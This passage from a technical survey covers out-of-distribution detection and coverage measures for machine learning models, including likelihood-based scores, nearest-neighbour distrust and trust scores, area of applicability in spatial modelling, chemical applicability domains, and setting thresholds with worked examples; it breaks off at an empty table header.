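### Small estimation errors

Zhang and colleagues reject the typical-set account because it implies that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 can produce images of house numbers. They would not expect to find one even among infinitely many samples. If the supports of the CIFAR-10 and house-number distributions don't overlap, any house number has zero density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, and the failure must come from errors in the model.

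Their example shows how small the errors can be. Suppose the true distribution gives equal probability to a million photographs and none to 10,000 images of house numbers. A model assigns 1% of the probability to the house numbers and the rest to the photographs, divided equally within each group. Each house number then has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each photograph 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, so every house number has a higher likelihood than every photograph. Yet the average negative log-likelihood of the photographs rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255 nats, and 99% of the images that the model generates are photographs.

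*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) uses a formula that helps to explain this. If M is the model and H stands for entropy, the average log-likelihood of ID inputs minus that of OOD inputs is

KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P).

In the example, this is 4.61 − 0.01 + 9.21 − 13.82 = −0.01. The model fits the house numbers much worse than the photographs, which should make the house numbers detectable, but their lower entropy cancels the difference. The paper also shows that raising the entropy of OOD data can improve detection, and confirms this on ten pairs of datasets.

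The formula is compatible with both accounts. If M were exact and the supports were separate, KL(Q‖M) would be infinite and detection perfect. Zhang and colleagues admit that no one can test whether the supports are separate. They show that an image model can learn to give low density to particular OOD images without fitting its ID images any worse. So there are models that fit the ID images equally well and avoid the failure, but finding one this way requires knowing the OOD images in advance.

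### Repairs to the likelihood

Researchers have proposed several scores that use the same generative models differently.

| Method | Score | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality test | Gap between −ln p(x) and its training average | OOD inputs have unusually high or low likelihoods |
| Ensemble (WAIC) | Average of ln p(x) over several models, minus its variance | Separately trained models disagree about OOD inputs |
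| Likelihood ratio | ln p(x) − ln b(x), where b is a background model | Both models respond alike to irrelevant features such as smoothness |
| Density of states | How common x's statistics are among training inputs | OOD inputs are unusual in at least one statistic |

The background model can be trained on the training images with randomly altered pixels or on a broad collection of images, or it can be a general image compressor. If smoothness raises both likelihoods equally, subtracting one from the other removes its effect.

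Density-of-states estimation, by Morningstar and colleagues, computes several statistics for each input, estimates how often their values occur in the training data, and flags inputs with rare values. For Glow, ln p(x) is the sum of the noise's log-density and a term for how much the network stretches the space around the image. If these two terms are usually about −3,000 and +1,000, an image with −3,500 and +1,500 has an ordinary total of −2,000, but both terms are unusual. The table shows the results for this method and the other scores, all with Glow.

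| Training → OOD images | Likelihood | Typicality | WAIC | Likelihood ratio | Density of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.143 | 0.064 | 0.973 |
| Celebrity faces → CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.323 | 0.861 |
| House numbers → CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.532 | 0.520 | 0.569 |

Density of states largely solves the house-number problem. The likelihood ratio does not help with it, though Morningstar and colleagues suggest that the ratio may work better with autoregressive models, which predict an image piece by piece, than with Glow. No method does much better than chance on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10's but show new classes. Typicality and density-of-states scores are still used as baselines, for example in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning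 in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a benchmark for recordings of brain activity.

As Zhang and colleagues note, a test that rejects unusually high likelihoods also catches inputs to which the model mistakenly assigns a high likelihood. The success of typicality tests therefore does not prove the typical-set account.

They also prove that no single statistic can detect every alternative distribution. Suppose P is a two-dimensional normal distribution, symmetric around the origin, and Q is P restricted to the two quadrants where both coordinates have the same sign. P's density depends only on distance from the origin, which has the same distribution under P and Q, so even the exact density has an AUROC of 0.5. This failure doesn't matter for coverage, though, because q(x)/p(x) is never more than 2.

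### Contributions to an estimated KL divergence

Garg, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *In- or Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dual Divergence Estimation*, avoid modelling p(x). They use the identity

KL(Q‖P) = max over f of [average of f(x) over Q − ln(average of e^f(x) over P)].

The best f is the logarithm of the density ratio, up to a constant, so f(x) measures how much each input contributes to the divergence. In case 1, where children rise from 1% to 50% of X-rays, f is ln 50 = 3.91 for a child and ln 0.505 = −0.68 for an adult. Their average over deployment is 1.61, as before. In case 2, the reverse shift, no input has a value above 0.68. The score therefore distinguishes a rare-to-common shift from its reverse, and in case 1 it gives each child's X-ray a high value.

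Garg and colleagues use a small network for f and train it on a classifier's embeddings of ID images and of a batch of test images. With ImageNet as the training data, their method's FPR@95 averaged 4% over 51 OOD collections, compared with 18% for ReAct, the best earlier method by this measure.

The comparison favours their method, because f learns from the images it has to detect, while the other methods score each image separately. When the researchers mixed 3,000 ID images into each test batch, the average rose to 10%. It was 12% when they trained f on artificially distorted images instead of the test batch. The network would also have very little to learn from if there were only a single infant among a thousand adults.

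### Diffusion-based scores

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its corrections point toward higher density of noisy images. Many detectors add different amounts of noise to an input, use the model to remove it, and measure the result. This approach works only if the model denoises inputs that resemble its training data differently from inputs that don't.

In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) compare the noisy and restored images at each noise level by pixel error, structure, perceptual similarity, texture and other measures. They combine the results into one vector and check whether it is unusual among vectors from ID images. With ImageNet as the training data, the average AUROC was 0.740, compared with 0.653 for the best classifier-based score they tested. With CIFAR-10, it was 0.826, slightly below the Mahalanobis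 score's 0.842. On tables of numbers, a version with two measures reached 0.86, compared with 0.84 for reconstruction error alone.

The vectors also help identify the kind of shift. For ImageNet, a small network trained on labelled examples classified the shift correctly in 62% of cases when it used the vectors, against 34% when it used all the classifier-based scores together. For CIFAR-10, both figures were about 71%. This could help a hospital distinguish a faulty scanner from a new disease, but only if the hospital already has examples of both. The method is also slow, because the model must process each input at many noise levels.

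*SCOPED* (Barkley, 2025) reduces the computation needed by combining the log-density's curvature with the size of its gradient. In its simplest form, the method runs the model once and calculates one derivative. It then checks how common the resulting value is in ID data, as density-of-states estimation does. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the gradient has a length of about 31.6 at a typical sample and 0 at the centre, so such a score can distinguish the centre from typical samples.

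*DUO* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.897 over 12 pairs of image collections, against 0.838 for EigenScore, the strongest earlier method in its comparison. These averages cannot be compared with those of Jaziri and colleagues, who used different collections.

Li and colleagues show how the basic assumption can fail. They used the training loss of a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet as the OOD score. The score worked reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals but failed on textures, which the model often restored accurately despite never having trained on them.

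### Better models and worse detection

Detection does not always improve as a generative model fits the training data better, as a simple example from Li and colleagues shows. ID inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and OOD inputs with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model is a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and an adjustable mean μ. The last column adds a case with OOD inputs on the other side of the ID inputs.

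| μ | KL(P‖M) | AUROC, OOD mean 2 | AUROC, OOD mean −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| Towards −∞ | Towards infinity | 0.921 | 0.079 |

Moving μ away from the OOD inputs makes the model wrong but improves detection, because the model no longer gives low density to ID inputs on the side opposite the OOD inputs. Choosing the right direction requires knowing where the OOD inputs lie. If they are on the side μ moves toward, the change makes detection worse.

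The conflict also appears in larger models. Li and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the embeddings of each ImageNet class, the model behind the Mahalanobis score. As they gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, the fit worsened and the detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Among flows trained on celebrity faces, those with the worst fit detected CIFAR-10 images poorly, but past a certain point a better fit lowered the AUROC.

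Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect when they used one Glow model as the true distribution and briefly trained a second one on its samples. The exact density detected celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.96, while the second model's less accurate density reached 0.98. They argue that this can happen only if the ID and OOD supports overlap, because the exact density would otherwise be a perfect detector.

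### Rare inputs and OOD inputs

An accurate density contains information about coverage. Suppose the training data have two well-separated classes, A with 99% of the examples and B with 1%, and each is normally distributed in two dimensions with the same spread. A density threshold that accepts 95% of training inputs rejects about 4% of A's inputs and all of B's, because even at B's centre the density is only 1/99 of the density at A's centre.

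If B rises to half of deployment inputs, the share of inputs rejected goes from 5% to 52%. If B instead falls from half of the training data to 1% of deployment inputs, the share stays at 5%. Density can therefore be used to distinguish the dangerous shift from the harmless one even when a classifier can easily separate A from B, where MSP fails.

In 1,000 dimensions, this advantage almost disappears. B's rarity lowers its log-density by ln 99 ≈ 4.6 nats, but the log-density within each class has a standard deviation of about 22 nats. The threshold rejects about 5% of A's inputs and 7% of B's. Density estimated on a few relevant features is therefore a better measure of coverage than density estimated on raw pixels.

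The right features depend on the task. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If the photographs are split evenly between dogs and cats, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, and a model of breed frequencies assigns every dog a low density. That is misleading if the aim is to detect other animals. But if the classifier has to name the breed, the low density correctly reflects how few examples of each dog breed it has to learn from.

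In either case, the dogs are valid training inputs. Whether an input is OOD depends on how likely it is under some alternative distribution. By Bayes' rule,

odds that x is OOD = (odds before seeing x) × q(x)/p(x),

where q is the density under that alternative. In the earlier example of a children's hospital, the density ratio for infants was 200. If an X-ray is equally likely beforehand to come from the training distribution or from that hospital, seeing that it shows an infant raises the probability of the hospital to 200/201, or 99.5%. If the alternative is a clinic that treats only adults, the same X-ray must come from the training distribution. Its density under P is equally low in both cases, and so is its coverage.

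## Judging single predictions from nearby training examples

A density estimate shows how rare an input is, but not whether similar training examples have the same label. A model might misdiagnose an infant's X-ray because few of its training images showed infants, or an adult's X-ray because the image lies on the border between two diagnoses. One way to check for both problems is to look up the training examples closest to the input, along with their labels. Measures based on these examples depend mainly on the training data rather than on the model's confidence.

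### Strong and weak distrust

Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, combine two quantities. Pₒ is the probability that an input is an outlier relative to the training data. Pᵤ is the probability that it lies in an uncertain region, where nearby training examples have different labels. Strong distrust requires both problems, and weak distrust requires at least one:

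- strong distrust = Pₒ × Pᵤ
- weak distrust = Pₒ + Pᵤ − Pₒ × Pᵤ

If Pₒ is 0.8 and Pᵤ is 0.3, strong distrust is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and weak distrust is 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.24 = 0.86. The journal version, *Reliability evaluation of individual predictions* (2024), keeps the formulas but renames the measures strongRU and weakRU, where RU stands for "representation and uncertainty".

Any outlier detector that gives a probability can supply Pₒ. Shahbazi and Asudeh's own method has three steps:

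1. Measure the distance from the input to its k-th nearest training example (k is 10 by default).
2. Find r, the share of training examples whose own k-th nearest neighbour is no farther away than that.
3. Calculate Pₒ = Φ((r − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. The analyst expects a share 1 − μ of the training data to be outliers, and σ expresses how uncertain that estimate is.

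The paper's example uses ten training examples, with k = 2, μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.1. The new input's second-nearest training example is 0.286 away. Nine of the ten training examples have a second-nearest neighbour closer than that, so r is 0.9 and Pₒ is Φ(1) = 0.84.

For two classes, Pᵤ is the entropy of the k neighbours' labels in bits. With ten neighbours, it is 0 if all have the same label, 0.47 if one differs, 0.88 if three differ and 1 if they split evenly. With more classes, the method ranks the entropy against that of the training examples, as in steps 2 and 3. For numerical answers, it does the same with the squared differences between the neighbours' answers and their average.

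Despite their names, these quantities are not probabilities of error. If one of an input's ten neighbours has a different label from the rest, Pᵤ is 0.47, although guessing the majority label would be wrong for only about 10% of such inputs. Pₒ also stops rising once an input is farther from its neighbours than every training example is from its own, so a slightly unusual adult and an image of a car could receive the same value. With the default settings of μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.1, Pₒ cannot exceed 0.84.

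Weak distrust is more useful than strong distrust for judging coverage, although Shahbazi and Asudeh treat high strong distrust as the more serious warning. If an infant's ten nearest neighbours are all adults with enlarged hearts, Pᵤ is 0, so strong distrust is 0 no matter how far away those adults are. Weak distrust then equals Pₒ, which can still be high.

The outlier component can also distinguish a dangerous shift from the reverse shift, which is harmless. Suppose children's X-rays make up 1% of the training data but 50% of the deployment data, and each is farther from its neighbours than any adult's X-ray. With the default settings, the average Pₒ rises from 0.11 in training to 0.46 in deployment. If the children's share instead falls from 50% to 1%, and the two groups are equally spread out, the average stays at 0.11.

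Reporting the two components separately also helps users choose a remedy. A high Pₒ is a reason to collect more examples like the input. If Pᵤ is high, more examples may not help, because the recorded features may not be enough to determine the answer.

### Tests of the distrust measures

Shahbazi and Asudeh tested their measures on 60 synthetic datasets and seven real ones. They grouped test inputs by distrust value and calculated each group's average error. The table shows the correlations they report between distrust and error.

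| Dataset | Prediction | Measure of error | Strong distrust | Weak distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | Income above $50,000 | False positive rate | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Danish road network | Altitude | Mean squared error | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| House sales near Seattle | Price | Mean squared error | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Diamonds | Price | Mean squared error | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Accuracy on the census records had a correlation of −0.88 with both measures. Error also tended to rise with distrust on the other real datasets, which covered credit card defaults, online discussion posts and handwritten digits. On the posts and digits, the models were more than 95% accurate overall, but their false positive rate was higher for inputs with high distrust.

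These correlations would be weaker for single predictions, because averaging within groups removes most of the variation between individual inputs. A measure can have a correlation of 0.9 across ten or fewer groups and still give many wrong warnings.

The choice of test data also made high-distrust inputs more common than usual. For most of the real datasets, the researchers moved outliers from the sample to the test set before training, which left the model with even fewer examples of unusual inputs. In the 2024 version, they repeated the test on four datasets without removing outliers from the training data and got similar results.

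The comparison with other methods consists of pictures of one synthetic dataset with three classes. For an input far from the training data, conformal prediction returned a single class at all three error levels tested, which wrongly suggested that the answer was clear. The classifier's probabilities also showed high confidence there. A rule requiring at least 50 training examples within a distance of 0.08 detected sparse regions but missed the borders between classes, while weak distrust was high in both.

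This shows that the methods measure different things, but it doesn't show that weak distrust predicts errors better. Shahbazi and Asudeh give no AUROC or similar figure for the competing methods on real data. They also don't report how much the combined measures improve on Pₒ or Pᵤ alone.

### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare the model's answer with the nearest training examples of each class. Their trust score is

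(distance to the nearest example of any other class) / (distance to the nearest example of the predicted class).

A high score means the input is much closer to the predicted class than to any other. If the score is below 1, another class is closer, which suggests the prediction may be wrong. To limit the effect of outliers and mislabelled examples, the method first removes the fraction α of each class's training examples whose tenth-nearest neighbour in the class is farthest away.

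The score is a ratio, so it doesn't show whether the distances themselves are large. Suppose inputs are single numbers and the training examples of classes A, B and C are at 0, 1 and 51.

| Input | Predicted class | Distance to that class | Distance to nearest other class | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 61 | C | 10 | 60 | 6 |
| 1,051 | C | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1.05 |

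The input at 61 is 50 times as far from its nearest training example as the input at 0.2, but it has a higher trust score. The score approaches 1 only when the input is much farther from the training data than the classes are from each other. If the closest example of the predicted class is at distance d from the input, and the nearest example of another class is at distance s from that example, the trust score is at most 1 + s/d.

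The trust score partly reflects how rare a class is. A rare class's training examples are farther apart, so a correct prediction of that class tends to have a lower score if the distance to the other classes stays the same. This effect is weaker in high-dimensional spaces, as it is for the k-nearest-neighbour OOD score.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, given enough data, a high enough trust score means that the classifier agrees with the best possible one, and a low enough score means that it disagrees. The proof assumes that whenever an input is closer to one class than to another by a certain ratio, the closer class is more likely. This may be reasonable near the training data, but the data cannot confirm it farther away. Agreement with the best possible classifier also doesn't rule out errors, because even that classifier is sometimes wrong where classes overlap.

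Jiang and colleagues used the trust score to rank the predictions of neural networks, random forests and logistic regression on five small public datasets. It consistently identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the model's own confidence did. The advantage shrank as they trained a network for longer and its accuracy improved.

The results for images were much weaker. The researchers tested networks on handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, measuring distances between embeddings from the networks' later layers. The trust score offered little or no improvement over the model's confidence, and the researchers describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiments didn't test the score on unfamiliar kinds of input.

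*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) later proposed another method for the same task. The method combines information from an adaptive neighbourhood of training examples.

### Area of applicability

Environmental scientists often measure soil or wildlife at a limited number of sites, then train a model to predict values elsewhere from climate and satellite data. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, cite a global map of soil nematodes (small worms) that included predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, although no training data came from there. They developed a method to show which parts of such a map the training data support.

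The method first calculates a dissimilarity index for each location:

1. Standardise each predictor, such as temperature or rainfall, using its mean and standard deviation in the training data.
2. Multiply it by its importance in the trained model.
3. Measure the distance to the nearest training example in these weighted predictors.
4. Divide by the average distance between all pairs of training examples.

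In one example, the nearest training example is 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, so the index is 1.07. An index of 0 means that a training example has identical predictor values. The index doesn't depend on geographic distance, so a distant mountain range can be well covered if the training data include mountains with a similar climate.

The area of applicability is the set of locations whose index is below a threshold derived from cross-validation. In cross-validation, researchers split the training data into parts called folds and test the model on each fold after training it on the others. Meyer and Pebesma calculate each training example's distance to the nearest example in a different fold, because the model made its test predictions over those distances. They originally set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the resulting indices.

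They chose this percentile using 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, each with 25 to 100 training sites. The true values were known everywhere, so they could compare the cross-validation error with the actual error across the map. The two differed by only 0.002 on average within the area of applicability, but the actual error was considerably higher outside it.

In one of these simulations, with 50 training sites and true values between 0 and 1, the root mean squared error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. Cross-validation had estimated an error of 0.08. The dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with the absolute error at each location, or 0.62 without the importance weights. The spread of predictions across the random forest's 500 trees did not match the pattern of errors. Trees trained on the same sites can give similar predictions in a region without training data.

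The area of applicability depends on how researchers cross-validate. In a version of the simulation with 500 sites in 50 clusters, dividing the sites at random gave an estimated error of 0.021, because each test site had near-identical neighbours in the training folds. Leaving out whole clusters gave an estimated error of 0.039 and a larger area of applicability. The actual errors inside the two areas were 0.024 and 0.043, so each estimate was roughly right for its area.

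An area of applicability shows where the cross-validation error should hold on average. That error may be large, so predictions inside the area can still be inaccurate.

### Local data point density

The dissimilarity index depends on only the nearest training example. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, point out that it gives the same value to a location near a single stray example as to a location surrounded by many. Their local data point density counts all the training examples within the threshold distance.

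The default threshold has also changed and, according to Schumacher and colleagues, is now the largest index in the training data after removing outliers. An index counts as an outlier if it exceeds the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

Suppose a model predicts the number of plant species at a site from annual rainfall alone. The nine training sites have 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0 and 6.0 metres of rain. With only one predictor, standardising and weighting don't affect the result. If each site is its own fold, the distances to the nearest other site are 0.1 metres for the first six sites, 0.2 and 0.3 for the next two, and 4.0 for the site with 6.0 metres of rain. The 25th and 75th percentiles of these distances are 0.1 and 0.2, so any distance above 0.35 is an outlier. The threshold is the largest distance that isn't an outlier,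 0.3 metres.

| New location | Distance to nearest site | Dissimilarity index | Inside the area? | Sites within 0.3 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 metres | 0.05 | 0.04 | Yes | 6 |
| 5.95 metres | 0.05 | 0.04 | Yes | 1 |
| 4.00 metres | 2.00 | 1.51 | No | 0 |

The first two locations have the same dissimilarity index, but only the count shows that the second depends on a single measurement. If that measurement is wrong, nothing nearby can correct it. Even if all the measurements are equally noisy, an average of six has a standard error about 2.4 times smaller than a single one. (With the original 95th-percentile rule, the stray site would raise the threshold to about 2.5 metres, and the location with 4 metres of rain would also count as inside.)

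Local data point density is closely related to the ball-mass measures. Divided by the number of training examples, it estimates the probability that a training example falls in a ball around the location. Cross-validation sets the ball's radius.

But that radius changes with the data. If sites are 0.1 metres apart, the radius is 0.1 metres and a location halfway between two sites has a count of 2. If they are 0.01 metres apart, the radius falls to 0.01 metres and the count at a halfway point is still 2, although the data are ten times as dense. To check whether new data have improved coverage, one should keep the old radius.

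Schumacher and colleagues tested the method on a simulated map of Europe with 100 training sites, placed either at random or in ten clusters.

| | Random sites | Clustered sites |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation error | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Actual error, whole map | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Actual error, inside the area | 0.044 | 0.078 |
| Average count among training sites | 15 | 26 |

Predictions tended to be more accurate where the count was higher. But the clustered sites had a higher average count despite a larger error inside the area. Clustered sites are often near-copies of one another, so ten of them may contain little more information than one. The two designs also used different cross-validation folds and therefore different thresholds. Counts are easier to interpret within one map than between maps.

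*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that calculates both the area of applicability and the local density. Researchers still recommend using the two together, as in a June 2026 conference talk summarised in R-bloggers' *Rethinking Validation for Spatial Machine Learning* (2026).

### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists faced the same problem earlier with quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models, which predict a property of a molecule, such as its toxicity, from its structure. A model trained on one family of compounds may be unreliable for another, so chemists define an applicability domain, the set of molecules for which they consider the model's predictions reliable.

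Regulators ask for such a domain because a prediction can replace a laboratory or animal test. In 2004, OECD countries agreed on principles for validating QSAR models, which include "a defined domain of applicability". Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, a company that wants to use a QSAR result instead of a test must show, among other things, that the substance falls within the model's domain.

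There is no single method for defining the domain. The common approaches differ in what they treat as being close to the training data:

- **Ranges.** A molecule is inside if each of its features, such as weight or solubility, lies between the lowest and highest training values. This ignores missing combinations of features. A stricter version uses the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training examples.
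- **Leverage.** For a linear model, the leverage of an input x is xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where X is the table of training features. It grows with distance from the centre of the data. A common limit is 3p/n, for p fitted coefficients and n training examples.
- **Similarity to neighbours.** Chemists often describe a molecule by a list of the substructures it contains, then divide the number that two molecules share by the number that occur in either. If one has 40 substructures, the other has 50 and they share 30, their similarity is 30/60 = 0.5.
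- **Local density.** The method checks how many training molecules lie near the new one, or how closely they are packed.

In the rainfall example, the three measures give different results. All three locations pass a range check because they are within the training range of 1.0 to 6.0 metres, even though the one at 4 metres is in a large gap. A linear model with an intercept has two coefficients, so the leverage limit is 3 × 2/9 = 0.67. The leverages are 0.13 at 1.25 metres, 0.33 at 4 metres and 0.94 at 5.95 metres. Leverage therefore accepts the location in the gap but rejects the one beside the stray site, while the dissimilarity index does the opposite.

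Leverage suits a linear model, which can predict accurately in a gap between training examples if the relation is linear. A random forest has no such rule for predicting in the gap. Meyer and Pebesma rely on the nearest training example, but they also cite alternatives from chemistry that use several neighbours or local density.

### The choice of distance

Meyer and Pebesma note that replacing rainfall with its logarithm would leave a random forest's predictions unchanged but could greatly change the area of applicability. Shahbazi and Asudeh found similar distrust values with three standard distance formulas, but the data had only two features. They acknowledge that, for images and text, the measures can only be as accurate as the embeddings.

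Weighting features by importance can also fail when a feature seems unimportant only because the training data don't cover the cases in which it matters. If the normal size of the heart relative to the chest hardly varies with age among adults, age will have almost no importance in a model trained on adults. Age then has little effect on the dissimilarity index, so an infant may fall inside the area of applicability. Meyer and Pebesma suggest that experts could set the weights instead, which might prevent this if the experts know that age matters.

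A network's embeddings can hide the same gap. For example, a network may place a healthy infant's X-ray among those of adults with enlarged hearts. Both distrust measures are then near 0, and the trust score and local density are high, so all four measures indicate that a wrong diagnosis is reliable.

### High-dimensional data

With many features, distances become so similar that comparing them is of little use. Suppose two classes are normally distributed in 1,000 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and their centres are 10 apart. A classifier that uses the direction between the centres can separate the classes almost perfectly. But an input is typically about √2,000 = 44.7 from a random member of its own class and √2,100 = 45.8 from a random member of the other. The ratio is only about 1.02, so a trust score based on these raw distances would barely distinguish right predictions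 from wrong ones.

Jiang and colleagues' theory shows the same problem. One term in their bound for estimating where each class is concentrated shrinks as n^(−1/(2D)), where n is the number of training examples and D is the number of dimensions. Halving that term takes 2^(2D) times as much data, or 16 times as much for two dimensions and about a million times for ten. If the data lie near a smooth surface with fewer dimensions, the surface's dimension replaces D without any change to the method, so halving the term for a three-dimensional surface takes 64 times as much data.

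Reducing the number of dimensions can therefore help, but Jiang and colleagues still found little benefit from the trust score on images after reducing the embeddings to 20 dimensions.

### Computing costs and access to training data

Neighbour-based measures require the training data, or a summary of them, after training. A hospital that buys a commercial tool usually has neither. If the vendor cannot share patients' X-rays, it would have to calculate the measures itself.

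Shahbazi and Asudeh propose training two additional models, one to predict the distance to an input's k-th nearest neighbour and the other to predict the entropy of the neighbours' labels. The data owner generates artificial inputs, calculates the correct values for them and doubles the number of inputs until the models are accurate enough. Users then need only the two models. In the worst case, the required number of inputs grows exponentially with the number of features, although the researchers needed far fewer in practice. The two models can also be wrong in sparse regions, where accurate warnings matter most.

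Computing time is a smaller obstacle for moderate datasets. In Shahbazi and Asudeh's tests, building a search index for 100,000 examples took less than a second, and the time per query hardly changed as the dataset grew. Calculating local data point density requires the distance from every location to every training example. For a map of plant species in South America, with 226,962 locations and 703 training sites, that is about 160 million distances. The CAST software can divide a large map into tiles and process them in parallel.

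### Models that generalise beyond their neighbours

Meyer and Pebesma give an example in which a random forest's error does not keep rising as inputs move farther from the training data. They interpret a high dissimilarity index as a sign that the error is unknown rather than large.

The distinction matters more for models that learn rules that hold over a wide range. For example, the commercial tool trained on adult X-rays still ranked most pairs of normal and abnormal X-rays of children correctly. A distance measure that included age would have placed all these children's X-rays far from the training data, and rejecting them all would have discarded many useful predictions.

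Distance also tracks error more closely in some tasks than in others. In Meyer and Pebesma's simulation, the predictors determined the outcome almost exactly, so error came mainly from a lack of similar training data. They expect a weaker relation when the predictors explain little of the outcome, because a prediction can then be poor even where training data are dense.

Close neighbours can also mislead under concept shift. If doctors adopt a new definition of an enlarged heart, a prediction that is now wrong can still have low distrust and a high trust score. Detecting this requires new labelled examples, because the inputs may look the same as before.

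## Setting a threshold and checking that the score predicts errors

Before an OOD score can affect any decision, someone has to choose a threshold and check that the model really makes more errors above it. Developers can do this in four steps:

1. Choose a score that suits the network and the shifts they expect.
2. Calculate the score for held-out ID data and find the threshold that accepts a chosen share of them, often 95%.
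3. Decide what happens to inputs above the threshold.
4. Test the procedure on groups that they deliberately left out of training.

The ID data must be held out because a model's own training examples score as more familiar than new ID inputs do. With a nearest-neighbour score, for instance, each training example is its own nearest neighbour, at distance 0. The held-out sample should also be large. If a threshold flags 5% of 1,000 held-out inputs, the true rate for ID inputs could easily be from 3.6% to 6.4%.

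Accepting 95% is a convention, and a hospital could base its threshold on costs instead. If a wrong diagnosis costs 50 times as much as a second reading by a radiologist who would correct it, a second reading is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 1 in 50. To set the threshold this way, the hospital needs an estimate of the error rate at each value of the score.

### The base-rate problem

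Suppose 1% of a model's 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector flags 5% of ID inputs and 40% of OOD inputs.

| | Inputs | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
| OOD | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 10,000 | 535 | 9,465 |

Only 40 of the 535 flags are right, or about 7%. AUROC and FPR@95 don't reflect this, because neither depends on how common OOD inputs are. If 10% of inputs were OOD, 400 of 850 flags would be right, or 47%. With 1% OOD inputs and the same false alarm rate, only 17% of flags would be right even if the detector caught every OOD input.

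Flagging an ID input can still be useful if the model is likely to get it wrong. Suppose the model errs on 20% of flagged ID inputs, 4% of accepted ID inputs and half of OOD inputs. It is then wrong on 119 of the 535 flagged inputs (22%) and about 406 of the 9,465 accepted ones (4%). The flags identify OOD inputs poorly, but the flagged 5% of inputs contain 23% of the errors.

### Handling flagged inputs

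The model can decline to answer a flagged input, or the hospital can refer it to a person. If a radiologist needs five minutes for each, reviewing 535 flagged inputs takes about 45 hours. The workload can rise sharply after the input distribution shifts, which is when the hospital most needs the reviews.

Reviewers should also label a random sample of accepted inputs. Otherwise the hospital learns nothing about the errors the detector misses, which in this example outnumber those it catches by more than three to one.

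Developers can use the labelled inputs as new training data, especially if many of the flagged inputs belong to one poorly covered group. After retraining, they must set the threshold again, because the new model will produce different outputs and embeddings.

### Comparing the score with errors

One can check whether a score tracks errors by sorting labelled test inputs into bands by score and counting the errors in each band. The table does this for 1,000 inputs, 100 of which a hypothetical model gets wrong. It compares a distance score with MSP, the model's confidence in its predicted class.

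| Band of 200 inputs | Errors, distance | Errors, MSP | Error rate up to this band, distance | Error rate up to this band, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least unusual | 4 | 2 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Second | 6 | 4 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Third | 10 | 8 | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Fourth | 20 | 22 | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Most unusual | 60 | 64 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The last two columns show the curve of error rate against acceptance rate. If the model answers the first four bands and declines the fifth, its acceptance rate is 80% and its error rate is 5.0% with the distance score or 4.5% with MSP. If the score were unrelated to errors, each band would contain about 20 errors and the error rate would be about 10% at every acceptance rate.

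The distance score clearly tracks errors here, but MSP tracks them slightly better and needs no extra computation. The distance score could still add information beyond MSP. One can test this by taking inputs with similar MSP, such as 90–95%, and checking whether errors become more frequent as distance increases.

Results on familiar data may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs. Developers can therefore train the model without one hospital or age group, then repeat the comparison on the group they left out. They need to do this with several groups, because a score they chose for its results on one group will probably look better on that group than on others.

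### Competence regions in domain generalisation

Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, ran this kind of test on six image collections. Each collection has four to ten domains, such as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained nine kinds of classifier on all the domains in a collection except one, then calculated nine scores on the omitted domain. Repeating this for 32 omitted domains produced 288 networks and, with nine scores for each, 2,592 experiments.

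A model's competence region is the set of inputs that score below the threshold. The table shows results for a threshold that accepted 95% of held-out images from the training domains. The gain is the increase in accuracy, in percentage points, from answering only the accepted images. PACS contains the four styles above, and Terra Incognita contains pictures from wildlife cameras at different locations. ViM combines the logits with the part of the embedding that lies outside the main directions of variation.

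| Score | PACS, gain | PACS, acceptance rate | Terra Incognita, gain | Terra Incognita, acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
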